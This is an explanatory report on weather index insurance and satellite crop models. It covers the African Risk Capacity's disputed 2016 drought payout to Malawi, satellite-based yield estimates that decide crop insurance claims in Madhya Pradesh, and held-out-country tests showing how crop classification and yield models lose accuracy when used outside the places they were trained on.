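ARC paid Malawi from its own capital, which came largely from interest-free British and German loans and also backs its policies with other African governments. ARC had passed more than half of that year's drought risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, but Kramer and colleagues report that the reinsurance still used the original settings and did not cover Malawi's claim.

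ARC may have had no legal duty to pay, since the original policy tied the payout to the model's result and not to the drought. ARC issued an amended policy after the loss. That month, Germany said publicly that the case must not become a precedent for negotiating payouts. ARC denied negotiating, although a Malawian newspaper had reported in September that the finance minister expected $4 million. Malawi could at least take its case to ARC's board, which gave it far more leverage than a farmer in India would have when contesting a satellite-based insurance claim.

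### Basis risk before and after 2016

ARC told ActionAid that it had not expected basis risk to be a problem for a whole country. That expectation has some logic, because a storm that misses one farm hits another and local errors average out. But an error in a national model setting affects every district that uses it.

An earlier insurance scheme in Malawi, which ran for four years with British and World Bank support, based payouts on a national drought index. It never paid out, because good rain in one part of the country always offset drought in another. ARC's model also ranked two consecutive seasons in the wrong order. ARC calculated that the same insurance would have paid $15.6 million for the 2014–15 season, when 2.8 million people needed food. That is nearly twice what it paid for the next season, when more than twice as many people needed food.

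Kramer and colleagues compared modelled with historical response costs across ARC's member countries. The two correlated reasonably well in Burkina Faso, Senegal, Zimbabwe and Kenya's rangelands. In many other countries the correlation was low or too uncertain to be useful, partly because there are few records. Ghana, for example, had only one year of data. These records are too limited to show that the model is inaccurate in those countries or to justify much confidence in it.

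The dispute damaged trust in ARC. e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), which the British government commissioned, found that people widely saw the late payout as a failure of both the model and ARC's procedures. Malawi did not renew its policy for 2016–17. ARC has since adopted principles for handling basis risk, which it lacked in 2016. It also now monitors food security on the ground during the season and takes more care over the data used in customisation.

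These changes have not removed the delays. *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues, 2024) examined 16 drought payouts from 2020 to 2023. The median payout came 116 days after the end of the season, or 68 days excluding countries where the model's estimates had not matched losses on the ground. ARC's target is under 30 days from the trigger. The evaluation also found mixed attitudes to Africa RiskView and "significant concerns about its performance".

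Malawi later rejoined ARC, and *Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity Payment Process* (Charlot and Mwamlima, 2024) assesses a payout for the 2021–22 season. The policy's next big test was the drought of 2023–24, which, like the one in 2016, followed an El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that often brings dry weather to southern Africa. The policy paid without a reported dispute. Malawi declared a disaster in March 2024 and received a cheque for $11.2 million on 2 August, according to ReliefWeb's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group issue $11.2 million* (2024). The payment took about four months, compared with nine after the 2016 drought, and came early enough to move food before the November rains closed remote roads. It was meant to help some 353,000 households, at about $32 each. ARC expected to pay a total of $62 million across Malawi, Mozambique, Zambia and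 Zimbabwe.

The 2024 payouts show that the policies can respond to a major drought, but they provide little evidence of accuracy, because the announcement doesn't compare the model's counts with field surveys. The model no longer produces very low estimates for Malawi. For the 2024–25 season, it estimated that drought could affect up to 9 million people there, according to Capacity4dev, a European Commission website.

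ARC's most recent reported success came from its cyclone insurance, which uses a separate model from its drought insurance. After two cyclones struck Madagascar in February 2026, the government received $5.6 million within weeks, according to allAfrica's *When Climate Shocks in Hit Hardest, African Development Bank Climate Risk Insurance* (2026). Cyclones last days and leave damage that is easy to date, while a drought develops over months and its effect depends on what farmers have planted.

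The African Development Bank and donor governments now help pay the premiums of several countries, including Malawi and Madagascar. If the model misses another drought, they will have paid part of the wasted premium, but the families who need food will still have to wait for it.

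## Satellite yield estimates and crop insurance claims in Madhya Pradesh, 2023–2026

In Madhya Pradesh, a large farming state in central India, a satellite-based estimate of the local yield now determines whether most soybean, rice and wheat farmers receive a crop insurance payment. Large soybean growers complain that their payouts have shrunk. Insurers and officials say the old payouts were too high because farmers had persuaded local officials to record false yields. Some of those records probably were false, but the same records were used to set the benchmark for today's claims and to train the model that estimates today's yields. Nobody has published an independent measurement of how accurate those estimates are.

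### One yield for the whole village

India's national crop insurance scheme, the Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana (PMFBY), insured about 23 million farmers in the 2025 monsoon season, 2.7 million of them in Madhya Pradesh, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana* (2026).

PMFBY is mainly index insurance based on the average yield of an insurance unit, usually a village or village council area. Everyone in the unit who insured the same crop should receive the same payment per hectare. An insurance executive explains in Rural Voice's *Fasal Bima* that surveyors assess individual farms only after local disasters such as hail or a cloudburst, which farmers must report within 72 hours.

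Mahaur and Khurana (2026), in *Implementation of Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH) in Madhya Pradesh*, a study for the Centre for Science and Environment (CSE), a research and advocacy group in New Delhi, give the formula:

claim = (threshold yield − actual yield) ÷ threshold yield × sum insured

If the actual yield reaches the threshold, nobody in the unit receives anything. To set the threshold, officials average the best five of the last seven years and multiply by a percentage that the state chooses. In CSE's example, a village's best five soybean harvests average 1,110 kilograms a hectare, and 90 percent of that is 999. This year's yield is 750 kilograms, and farmers have insured each hectare for 42,000 rupees (somewhat under $500):

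(999 − 750) ÷ 999 × 42,000 ≈ 10,468 rupees per hectare

The "actual yield" in the formula is an estimate. PMFBY has mostly taken it from crop-cutting experiments, generally 8 to 24 for each crop in each unit. India conducts more than a million of these experiments a year, and late results delay claims.

The national government introduced YES-TECH (the Yield Estimation System based on Technology) in July 2023. Its estimates can replace part or all of the crop-cut figure. Mahaur and Khurana list Andhra Pradesh, Karnataka, Odisha, Rajasthan and Tamil Nadu as giving these estimates the minimum weight of 30 percent, and Haryana, Maharashtra and Uttar Pradesh as giving them 40 percent. Madhya Pradesh, which had run its own satellite pilot in 2022, went straight to 100 percent.

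### How the satellites produce a yield

The state's science council, which runs the system, maps where each crop grows and then estimates a yield for each unit. *YES-TECH for crop loss estimation*, a set of technical slides from the Centre for Science and Environment, describes two kinds of model.

For soybean and rice, which grow under monsoon cloud, the council estimates yields with machine learning. It trains a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a neural network on five years of data, which pair yields from crop-cutting experiments with inputs including radar reflections from the crop, measures of greenness and moisture, and rainfall. The trained models then estimate the current season's yield from that season's radar and weather data.

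For winter wheat, when skies are clearer, the council adds a semi-physical model, which follows the growth of the plant. In simplified form:

yield = sunlight absorbed × growth per unit of sunlight × reduction for stress × share of growth that becomes grain

This model needs no record of past yields, so false records can't distort it. But it depends on clear images and is weak at detecting damage that leaves the plant green.

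By August 2025, field agents had visited 130,989 ground-check points in the state, 41 percent of them in soybean. At each point, an agent uses a phone app to record details such as crop height, foliage and soil moisture. The visits provide plenty of data on which crop is growing where and whether it looks healthy, but nobody weighs a harvest at these points. The slides mention only 300 to 400 special crop-cutting experiments in the main growing districts. District officials also told Mahaur and Khurana that the ground-check visits sometimes become a formality to meet targets.

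Some of the other inputs are coarse. An area needs only 50 hectares of soybean to count as a unit, but the finer of the two rainfall datasets has cells 5 kilometres across, or 2,500 hectares. If a storm soaks one village and misses the next, the data may show the same rainfall for both.

### What an error costs the farmer

The insurers' own remote-sensing teams told Mahaur and Khurana that yield estimates could be off by 20 to 30 percent. Such an error can change a claim by a larger percentage, because it applies to the whole yield while the claim depends only on the shortfall. In CSE's example, the shortfall is 249 kilograms, and an estimate 20 percent too high would add 150 kilograms to the yield, removing most of that shortfall.

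The table applies such errors to CSE's example. The last column gives the satellite estimate a 30 percent weight and assumes the crop cuts are correct.

| Satellite estimate | Estimated yield (kg/ha) | Claim at 100% weight (rupees/ha) | Claim at 30% weight (rupees/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% too low | 600 | 16,775 | 12,360 |
| Correct | 750 | 10,468 | 10,468 |
| 20% too high | 900 | 4,162 | 8,577 |
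| 30% too high | 975 | 1,009 | 7,631 |

In Madhya Pradesh, if the satellite model overestimates yield by a third, the insurance claim falls to zero. A state that gives the satellite estimate a 30 percent weight is much less exposed to the model's errors but more exposed to any manipulation of the crop cuts.

The council has compared its estimates with crop cuts, and the two differ widely for soybean. In the 2024 monsoon season, the model came within 20 percent of the crop-cut yield in only 30 percent of 5,266 units, and within 30 percent in 44 percent. It came within 20 percent in 47 percent of units for irrigated rice, and in 67 percent for irrigated wheat in the winter of 2023–24. If the crop cuts were right, the insurers' figure of 20 to 30 percent would be far too optimistic for soybean.

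The crop cuts may be wrong, since they are small samples and the state's whole argument for satellites is that people tampered with them. But if farmers were still pushing recorded yields down in 2024, the crop cuts should mostly have come out below the model. Instead, the units that disagreed by more than 20 percent split almost evenly, with 1,824 in one direction and 1,881 in the other. Farmers also had less reason to tamper by then, because the crop cuts no longer decided soybean claims. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from ordinary error in one or both methods.

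Maharashtra has a similar problem. Vinaykumar Awate, a senior agriculture official there, described "tremendous variations" between the two methods in some districts and called for independent analysis, as Down To Earth (2026) reported from a CSE panel in May. In Madhya Pradesh, the reviewer is the National Remote Sensing Centre, which has the expertise but also helped run the 2022 pilot and mentors the state on the system.

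### False yields in the records

Mahaur and Khurana interviewed about 50 farmers in 13 villages in Bhopal, Sehore and Vidisha, three districts where farmers had demanded an end to satellite-based claims. They also spoke to local and state officials, the science council and three insurers.

Small farmers said that large growers had used their friendships with politicians and with the patwari, the village land-records official, to obtain payouts bigger than their losses. One smallholder in Vidisha had watched the patwari's relatives receive claims year after year while his own losses went unpaid, and he had still received nothing under the new system. District officials agreed that people had often under-reported yields, and said that some claims had involved no loss at all. They thought the growers were protesting because they could no longer influence the result. Nivedita Mandal of the insurer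 HDFC Ergo said at the May panel that before YES-TECH, official production figures and claims for lost crops had both been high.

This testimony deserves some weight because smallholders, unlike insurers, don't gain when claims fall, and the district officials were admitting to misconduct in their own administration. But it can't establish how many villages had false yields or how false they were. The smallholders' account is also hard to reconcile with the scheme's rules, under which a falsely low yield should have raised the payment for every insured farmer in the unit. Perhaps the favoured growers lived in other units, or received individual payments for local disasters. Mahaur and Khurana don't explain the discrepancy.

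CSE's second example illustrates how old manipulation could reduce claims now. The yield this year is again 750 kilograms, but the village's records for earlier years are all low, between 750 and 900. The best five average 847 kilograms, so the threshold is 762.3:

(762.3 − 750) ÷ 762.3 × 42,000 ≈ 677 rupees per hectare

The same harvest earned 10,468 rupees in the first example. The same threshold applies to everyone in the unit, so a smallholder who gained nothing from the false records loses as much per hectare as the neighbour who arranged them.

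However, the example requires someone to have falsified low yields in most years. The threshold excludes the two worst of the seven years, so one or two faked disasters would barely change it. Such widespread falsification is conceivable, since low reports lead to payouts as long as older, higher yields keep the threshold high, but it is a stronger claim than that people sometimes cheated.

Neither CSE nor the insurers address the further difficulty that the crop-cut records also trained the soybean model. Suppose officials had recorded every past yield in the first example at 80 percent of its true value. The threshold would drop from 999 to about 799. But a model that accurately fit those records would also put this year's yield at 600 instead of 750, and the claim would still be 10,468 rupees because the two errors cancel.

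The insurers' explanation therefore works only if the model has largely escaped the errors in its training data, yet state officials blame those same errors for any inaccuracy in the model. The two explanations can't both be fully true. A difference in scale might partly reconcile them, since each threshold belongs to a single unit, while the council groups districts into 13 clusters to estimate soybean yields. In a village with heavily falsified records, the threshold would be much too low and the model's estimate less so, so claims would fall. In a village in the same cluster with accurate records, the threshold would be correct and the estimate slightly low, so claims would rise. That would fit the reports of winners and losers, but testing it would take unit-level figures on thresholds, estimates and past claims.

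State officials expect the problem to fade as satellite estimates replace crop cuts in the records. This should make the threshold more comparable to the current yield, since both would come from the same kind of measurement. But retraining a model on its own estimates gives it no new information about real harvests. If it misses a kind of damage today, the records will show a good yield, and the next model will learn from that error.

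Mahaur and Khurana suggest temporarily replacing the threshold with an "ideal" yield that reflects what the land can produce. This would keep honest farmers from being penalized for past manipulation. But using the ideal yield could lead to overpayment if the model still underestimates yields, so the state would need to check the model first.

### Empty pods and passing deer

Several soybean growers described fields that looked lush and ready to harvest but had no beans in the pods. A farmer from Badjhiri, in Bhopal district, asked, "How can a satellite capture what is happening inside the pod?" A government field adviser confirmed multiple cases in Bhopal.

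Radar and optical sensors measure the crop's canopy of leaves and stems. In wheat and rice, canopy growth tracks the final yield closely, which may be why the model's estimates match crop cuts more often for those crops. Soybean can grow a full canopy and still fail to fill its pods. District officials also said that some farmers sow at nearly double the recommended seed rate, which makes the crop's condition harder to judge from above. The model could still detect some pod failures indirectly if the weather that caused them had also preceded low yields in the training data.

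State officials replied that the empty pods were probably caused by poor farm management or the choice of seed, not by a flaw in the technology. But whatever the cause, the village harvested fewer beans, and a crop-cutting experiment would have recorded the lower weight. If the state doesn't want to insure losses from bad seed, it should exclude them openly rather than rely on a model that happens to miss them.

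The complaint about animals is weaker. A farmer in the village of Khamaliya in Sehore said that a herd of deer had ruined his crop a few days earlier, and asked what the satellite would do about it. The satellite would probably do nothing, but honestly conducted crop cutting would rarely have helped him either, because one trampled field hardly changes a village's average, which is an ordinary case of basis risk. The standard policy didn't cover the damage anyway, and in December 2025 the government outlined optional cover for attacks by wild animals, according to Agri Times' *PMFBY clarifies crop loss criteria, expands cover for wild animal damage* (2025).

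Another grievance seems to have a cause other than the satellite estimates. District officials cited two farmers with adjacent fields of equal size who received 40,000 and 60,000 rupees for similar damage. Two farmers with the same crop in the same insurance unit should get the same amount, even if the yield estimate is wrong. A unit boundary may run between the fields, or one payment may include a separate claim for a local disaster, but the farmers had no way to find out.

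### Why claims fell in three districts

Between 2018 and 2024, claim payments for monsoon crops in Bhopal, Sehore and Vidisha fell 75 percent, from about 2.18 billion rupees to 552 million, and payments for winter crops fell 92 percent, from 1.1 billion to 93 million (Down To Earth, 2026).

Satellite estimates alone don't explain the timing of the changes in claims. Statewide, soybean claims per insured hectare fell by 78 percent between 2020 and 2021, the year before the satellite pilot began. By 2023 they had fallen by nearly half from their 2021 level, but in 2024 they were slightly higher than in 2021. Rice claims per hectare doubled in the pilot's first year and have mostly stayed up, which supports the state's report that rice growers in Jabalpur district have begun to receive claims after several years without any.

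Weather explains part of the earlier peak. Heavy rain damaged soybeans in 2019 and 2020, and Sehore had 37 percent more rain than normal in the 2020 monsoon, according to Krishi Jagran. State officials say losses have been lighter since 2022, but the farmers whom Mahaur and Khurana met insisted they had lost crops almost every year.

Random errors in the model can't explain a lasting fall in claims either. Estimates that are too low trigger extra payments, while estimates that are too high in a good year don't reduce payments, so random errors would slightly raise total claims. To lower total claims, the model would have to overestimate yields particularly in bad years. A random forest could do this because it averages the examples it learned from, so its estimates tend to be closer to normal than the actual yields.

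The council's own comparison suggests where this might have happened. Only 7 percent of units in the cluster containing Vidisha and Bhopal had a soybean estimate within 20 percent of the crop cuts, compared with 20 percent in Sehore's cluster. The model usually gave a higher yield than the crop cuts in one cluster, which reduces claims, and a lower yield in the other. If the slides use the same sign for soybean as for wheat, the higher estimates were in the Vidisha and Bhopal cluster. In Sehore, where farmers complained just as loudly, the model would then have supported larger claims than the 2024 crop cuts.

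Mahaur and Khurana conclude that claims fell mainly because false reporting had inflated earlier ones, and they recommend that other states move gradually towards a 100 percent weight. Their interviews make this explanation plausible for some of the old claims. But the study can't separate the effect of manipulation from that of better weather or a model that overestimates yields, because nobody in it weighed a crop or compared a unit's estimate with its true yield. The districts were a reasonable choice for investigating a protest, but findings from them can't be generalized to the whole state.

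The case for a 100 percent weight is even weaker. For wheat, satellite estimates agree with crop cuts well enough to justify a larger role. But for soybean, a state that copied Madhya Pradesh would base the whole claim on estimates that differ from crop cuts by more than 30 percent in most units. A sensible first step would be for people with no stake in the claims to weigh crops in a few hundred randomly chosen units and compare both methods with the results. Other states would need to repeat this on their own farms, because a yield model that works in one state can fail in another.

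Satisfied farmers mentioned speed most often as a benefit, and under the old system payouts had sometimes arrived years late. But payouts under the new system can still be slow. In July 2026, about nine months after the soybean harvest, the chief minister transferred 14.6 billion rupees to 1.05 million farmers for the 2025 monsoon season, according to Prokerala's *MP CM transfers Rs 1,460 crore crop insurance to farmers* (2026). The payouts averaged roughly 13,900 rupees and went to about 39 percent of insured farmers.

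### The one-rupee payouts

In November 2025 the national agriculture minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, ordered an investigation into insurance payments of 1, 3, 5 and 21 rupees, which he called "a mockery of farmers". Some of the cases came from Sehore, in his constituency, and others from Maharashtra. The evidence that the satellite system was at fault is thin.

FnB News' *State delays in providing due shares should not tarnish Centre's image* (2025) describes two cases in Sehore. One farmer had a recorded loss of zero and received one rupee. The formula pays nothing for zero loss, so the rupee probably came from an administrative adjustment. The other farmer had a recorded loss of 0.004806 percent and also received one rupee, which is what the formula would pay on about half a hectare insured at 42,000 rupees a hectare. With a threshold of 999 kilograms a hectare, that loss is a shortfall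 of 48 grams a hectare. No method can measure a village's yield that finely. A minimum payment or a rule to ignore tiny shortfalls would prevent such results.

Officials told Chouhan that farmers had filed separate applications for different fields and crops, and that the tiny sums were balances after earlier part-payments. According to KNN India's *Agriculture Minister Orders Probe Into Nominal PMFBY Payouts After Farmer Complaints* (2025), he rejected this as a justification and ordered field checks and a scientific review of the remote-sensing assessments. The government's long account of the scheme in August 2026 includes no findings from either.

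One-rupee payments also predate the satellite yield estimates. In 2020, The Asian Age's *Shocker from Madhya Pradesh* reported that a farmer in Sehore and another in Betul district had each received one rupee for crops damaged in 2019, three years before the pilot. Chouhan, then the state's chief minister, had released the money himself.

The clearest case linking a payment to satellite data comes from Maharashtra. Down To Earth's *When crop insurance fails farmers* reports that Baburao Patil, a rice farmer in Palghar district, received 2.30 rupees after a flood covered his whole crop in October 2025, and that the insurer cited "insufficient loss" in the satellite images. The payment came within days, so it was probably based on an assessment of his own field and not on a YES-TECH estimate of the village's yield. Some of the Sehore payments may also have been based on satellite estimates,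 but no published evidence connects them.

### No way to contest an estimate

A farmer who suspects that an estimate is wrong has few ways to challenge it. Under the old system, a farmer could watch the crop cut and argue with the patwari. That access made manipulation possible, but it also gave honest farmers a chance to object. Farmers told Mahaur and Khurana that they didn't know how their loss had been calculated or whom to ask. District officials, who are supposed to handle complaints, said that they often didn't know either.

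Insurers are much better placed than farmers to challenge a yield estimate. The state agriculture department shows them the estimates before a technical committee approves the yields, and they also run their own models. If the figures differ, the reviewers consider the insurers' figures. Mahaur and Khurana describe no similar step for farmers, although an estimate that is too high saves the insurer money and costs the farmer. Between 2021 and 2025, soybean premiums in the state totalled 112 billion rupees, most of it public money, while claims totalled 34 billion, according to NDTV's *Data Reveals Major Gap In Madhya Pradesh Farmers' Insurance Premium, Claims*.

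The national government runs a complaints portal and a helpline, 14447, and reports 2.6 million grievances since January 2024, with 99.66 percent resolved. In March 2026, Chouhan gave parliament a much lower figure of 271,000 complaints (News On AIR, 2026), so the two counts probably measure different things. Neither shows how many farmers challenged a yield estimate, or whether anyone ever changed one. The Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare told parliament in *Assessment of Crop Losses Through Satellite* (2025) that no stakeholder had reported a dispute over YES-TECH in its first monsoon season, but this is weak evidence of satisfaction because farmers can hardly dispute an estimate they have never seen.

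An appeal would also have to happen quickly. Malawi could send researchers months after its drought to ask households what they had planted, but nobody can weigh a soybean crop in the field once the farmer has harvested it. The state could publish each unit's threshold and a provisional estimate shortly before harvest, and let a group of farmers request an independent crop-cutting experiment while the plants are still standing. Large growers might try to influence those cuts too, so the inspectors should come from outside the district and choose the plots at random.

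Makhan Singh Mewada, who farms two hectares in Khamaliya, lost more than a third of his 2025 soybean crop to rain and animals. In August 2026, Down To Earth reported that he was still waiting for a payment or any word from the insurer. A month later, farmers drove more than 200 tractors through Bhopal district to protest about crop damage, satellite surveys and unpaid claims. Their leaders said the insurance money for 2024–25 had not arrived either, according to the Free Press Journal's *Over 200 Tractors Hit Roads As Farmers Rally Against Satellite-Based Crop Surveys* (2026).

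## Crop maps and yield models used in countries they were not trained on

Madhya Pradesh's yield model was trained on farms in that state, but many countries have too few field measurements to train their own models. Governments and aid agencies therefore use models trained on farms elsewhere. A held-out region test shows how much this distribution shift affects accuracy, because it scores the model on a region or country that contributed no training data. An ordinary accuracy test misses the effect because it scores the model on more farms from the same places as the training data.

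Models fail outside the countries they were trained on for three main reasons. Crops grow at different times of year, countries differ in what they grow and how much they harvest, and small mixed fields are hard to see from space and seldom surveyed. A larger model helps with some of this, but it can't determine how much maize a typical farm in an unsurveyed country produces.

### Maize yields in five African countries

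In *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, Adjei (2026) ran a held-out region test on 6,404 maize yields from Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania between 2017 and 2022. Most came from household surveys and agronomic trials that recorded the farm's location. Nigeria had almost no such records, so Adjei used official yields for administrative areas and placed each one at the centre of its area.

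Each yield came with a satellite image of the surrounding land, composited from the whole growing season. Adjei described the images in three ways. One was a conventional list of measurements, such as greenness, moisture and rainfall. The others were the outputs of two pretrained models, which had learned general visual patterns from large image collections before they were used on these farms. IBM and NASA had trained one, Prithvi, on satellite images, and the other, ViT-Base, had been trained on ordinary photographs. Adjei then used three standard statistical methods to predict yield from each description, which made nine yield models.

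Adjei tested every model twice. In the ordinary test, he shuffled all the farms together and predicted each fifth of them from the other four-fifths, so the prediction for a Rwandan farm drew on other Rwandan farms. In the held-out test, he trained on four countries and predicted the fifth. The score was R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared distances from the average yield)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. In the shuffled test, the nine models scored between 0.17 and 0.30. When tested on a country that was not in their training data, all nine scored between −0.03 and −0.09. Even these scores overstate the models' performance, because they use the average of all five countries together as the baseline. Measured against each country's own average, the models' mean scores ranged from −0.47 to −0.63.

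The 0.30 is also less impressive than it looks. Adjei calls it within-country performance, but a model can raise its score on the shuffled test by identifying which country a farm is in. Differences between the five national averages account for about 27 percent of the variation in the data, so a lookup table that gave every farm its country's average would score about 0.27 without using any images. Adjei trained the models on the logarithm of yield, which tends to pull predictions down and may have lowered their scores a little. On these figures, the models could barely tell high-yielding farms from low-yielding ones, even within the countries they were trained on. Their scores fell on the held-out test mostly because they could no longer use the national average.

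### Why Rwanda and Nigeria were hardest

Adjei also used a baseline with no satellite data. It predicted that every farm in the held-out country would harvest the average of the other four countries.

| Held-out country | Average yield (kg/ha) | Average of the other four (kg/ha) | Baseline's typical error (kg/ha) | Baseline's R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 3,278 | 2,627 | 1,719 | −0.17 |
| Tanzania | 3,255 | 2,638 | 1,779 | −0.14 |
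| Malawi | 1,918 | 3,041 | 1,768 | −0.68 |
| Rwanda | 3,993 | 2,504 | 2,392 | −0.63 |
| Nigeria | 1,256 | 3,034 | 2,157 | −2.12 |

All nine trained models had their largest errors in Rwanda, typically above 2,100 kilograms a hectare, and their smallest in Kenya and Tanzania. Across all five countries, the baseline's typical error works out at about 1,950 kilograms a hectare. The best trained model's was 1,850, so the satellite images and pretraining together reduced the error by about 5 percent.

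Rwanda's average recorded yield is about 1,500 kilograms above that of the other countries, and Nigeria's is almost 1,800 below. Two equally green fields can yield very different amounts of grain, depending on the seed, the soil and the fertilizer. If the model was trained on the relationship between greenness and grain only in other countries, it will tend to predict yields like theirs. Yields also vary more between farms in Rwanda than in any of the other countries, which adds to the error there.

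Part of the Nigerian gap may come from how people measured the yields. An official figure for a whole district differs from a weighed harvest on one farm, and the land at the centre of a district may not grow maize. Even with Nigeria left out, models using conventional measurements performed poorly, scoring between −0.14 and −0.28 on the other four countries. Trial plots could distort the comparison in the other direction, since researchers usually manage them better than farmers can afford to.

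Adjei concludes that the main obstacle is the difference in yield levels, not the quality of the image descriptions. The figures support this, and the remedy may be fairly cheap. If someone had weighed the maize from 100 randomly chosen plots in Rwanda, the sample average would probably have come within 370 kilograms of the true one, whereas using the other countries' average gave an error of almost 1,500. Such a sample would correct the national total, but it wouldn't show an insurer or an aid agency which districts had lost their crop.

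The test also put Prithvi at a disadvantage. Its designers built it to compare images from different dates, but Adjei gave it one composite image and did not adjust it to African farms. He limits his conclusion to this way of using the model and says that tuning it on African data has not been tried.

### Images from the wrong part of the season

Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, tested a public version of a newer, larger Prithvi with the sequence of images it was built for. The model takes three images of a place and sorts each pixel into one of 13 classes, such as corn, winter wheat or forest. Its makers had tuned it on about 5,000 samples from the United States. Kolluru and colleagues applied it unchanged to 37 areas in North America, South America and Europe and compared the results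 with existing regional maps.

On average, the model matched the reference map on 65 percent of pixels in the United States, 55 percent in South America, 46 percent in Canada and 40 percent in Europe. The match ranged from 84 percent around Kearney, Nebraska, to 24 percent around Ravenna, Italy.

To test how much timing matters, the team ran the model twice on each of eight of these places, once with images from the growing season and once with images from outside it in the same year. With the out-of-season images, accuracy fell from 84 to 36 percent at Kearney and from 76 to 10 percent at Urbana, Illinois. The model tells crops apart largely by when they turn green and dry out, and images from the wrong months show little of this. It still recognised water, buildings and natural vegetation fairly well.

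The model's confidence scores would have given a user little warning of these errors. At Kearney, its average confidence fell only from 85 to 76 percent while its accuracy fell by more than half. Across the eight places, the model was wrong on 12 to 51 percent of each out-of-season map while giving its answer a probability of at least 50 percent.

Kolluru and colleagues recommend a different warning signal. They run the model 20 times with parts of it randomly switched off and measure how uncertain the combined answer is. This uncertainty rose out of season at all eight places. But the out-of-season value at Kearney was lower than the in-season value at six of the other seven, so any threshold that flagged Kearney would also have flagged those six in-season runs. The signal is therefore useful only to someone who already has a correctly timed run of the same place for comparison, and who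 hardly needs the warning.

The paper attributes much of the decline between continents to mistimed images. The paired test shows that bad timing can cause a decline that large, but doesn't establish that it did so at the 37 sites. With well-timed images, the two European sites in the paired test still reached only 43 and 56 percent. Part of the shortfall also came from how the classes were defined. Merging three pairs of classes that the model often confused, such as forest and wetland, raised agreement by 19 points in Canada but only 4 in Europe. The European reference map is also only about 80 percent accurate.

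Timing is the easiest of these problems to fix, because a user can look up the local planting calendar before choosing the images. The model did best with images taken 45 to 90 days apart within the season.

### Where large pretrained models help

Pretrained models transfer well between neighbouring countries. In *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification*, Tong and Wang (2025) assembled 300,000 labelled points from eight countries, trained classifiers in one country and tested them in another. The systems they compared included AlphaEarth, a pretrained model that reduces a year of satellite data about each spot to 64 numbers, and CropNet, their own small network, which learns from a sequence of images taken every five days.

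| Trained in | Tested in | AlphaEarth accuracy | CropNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Belgium | 97% | 98% |
| France | United States | 80% | 80% |
| United States | France | 62% | 88% |
| United States | Australia | 46% | 88% |
| France | Argentina | 28% | 77% |

Tong and Wang also trained CropNet on altered copies of the data, in which the season started earlier or later, ran longer or shorter, or had brighter or dimmer crops. These changes imitate a move to another climate. CropNet's figures include the resulting gain in accuracy, which was 6 points in Argentina but less than 1 point in Belgium, where the season is much like France's.

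AlphaEarth was at a disadvantage in the southern hemisphere because its numbers summarise a calendar year, and a crop that grows from November to April is split across two years. Tong and Wang avoided this problem for CropNet by shifting its year by six months. But the calendar can't be the whole explanation, because they gave another pretrained model, Presto, the same months as CropNet and it scored only 45 percent in Australia.

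Larger models help somewhat. Kolluru and colleagues found that the newer Prithvi, with 600 million parameters, scored about 10 points higher in Europe and about 5 points higher in the United States than its 100-million-parameter predecessor. It still misclassified most European pixels. A pretrained model is a reasonable starting point for mapping Belgium with French data, but a small network with the right crop calendar would be a better choice for Argentina.

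This evidence has little bearing on smallholders. None of Tong and Wang's eight countries is in Africa. To avoid mislabelled edges, they also trimmed 30 metres inward from the edge of every mapped crop area, which would remove an isolated square field of 0.36 hectares.

### Small and mixed fields in Senegal

Small fields are normal in Senegal's groundnut basin. *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal* (Lisaius, Keshav and colleagues, 2026) used field records in which more than 92 percent of plots were under two hectares. The average cowpea plot in 2021 was 0.24 hectares, or about 24 pixels in a satellite image with 10-metre pixels. More than half of those pixels touch the edge of the field, where they also pick up whatever the neighbour grows.

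Lisaius and colleagues tested whether a model trained on one year's labels could map the next year's crops, since few organisations there can afford an annual survey. They trained classifiers on 2018 labels and tested them on 2019 crops. The classifier built on TESSERA, a pretrained model, identified 63 percent correctly, compared with 36 percent for the one built on AlphaEarth and 16 and 17 percent for two older methods.

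Random guessing among the five crops would be right 20 percent of the time. Labeling every field millet, a tougher baseline, would have been right about half the time in 2019. TESSERA beat that baseline by roughly ten points, and AlphaEarth fell short of it. The researchers helped develop TESSERA, so a test by another group would be useful. The older methods may have done worse than chance because farmers in the area alternate millet and groundnut. A classifier that learned the look of a field's soil rather than the growth of its crop would predict last year's crop.

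The labels were a problem for every method. The field teams recorded 78 percent of groundnut plots as mixed with a second crop in 2018, and none in 2019. Farmers are unlikely to have changed their planting that much in a year, so the teams probably changed how they filled in the form. Even when Lisaius and colleagues trained and tested TESSERA on the same year, its accuracy was 85 percent for 2018, 69 percent for 2019 and 57 percent for 2021, when there were also more crops to tell apart. They scored each mixed field by its main crop alone, so a map with a perfect score would still omit the second crop.

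### The same classifier where maize is rare

A classifier can go wrong in a new place even if it recognises every crop as well as before. Suppose it finds 80 percent of maize fields and wrongly flags 10 percent of other fields as maize. Apply it to 1,000 equal-sized fields in two districts:

| | Half the fields are maize | A tenth of the fields are maize |
|---|---|---|
| Maize fields found | 400 of 500 | 80 of 100 |
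| Other fields wrongly flagged | 50 of 500 | 90 of 900 |
| Total mapped as maize | 450 | 170 |
| Share of mapped maize that is maize | 89% | 47% |
| Error in maize area | 10% too low | 70% too high |
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 89% |

In the second district, most of what the map labels maize is something else, and the map overstates the maize area by 70 percent. Its overall accuracy is still higher than the other map's, because most fields there aren't maize and the classifier is better at recognising those. Choosing between the two maps by overall accuracy would therefore favour the one that is worse at identifying maize.

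The error in the total follows a simple rule. If p is the true share of maize, the map will show:

mapped share = 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)

The map misses some maize fields and labels some other fields as maize, and these errors cancel only when a third of the fields are maize. The map overestimates maize area below that share and underestimates it above. A developer who tests in a region where about a third of the fields are maize will find the total area almost exactly right and may not realise that this accuracy depends on the region.

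### Correcting a map with ground points

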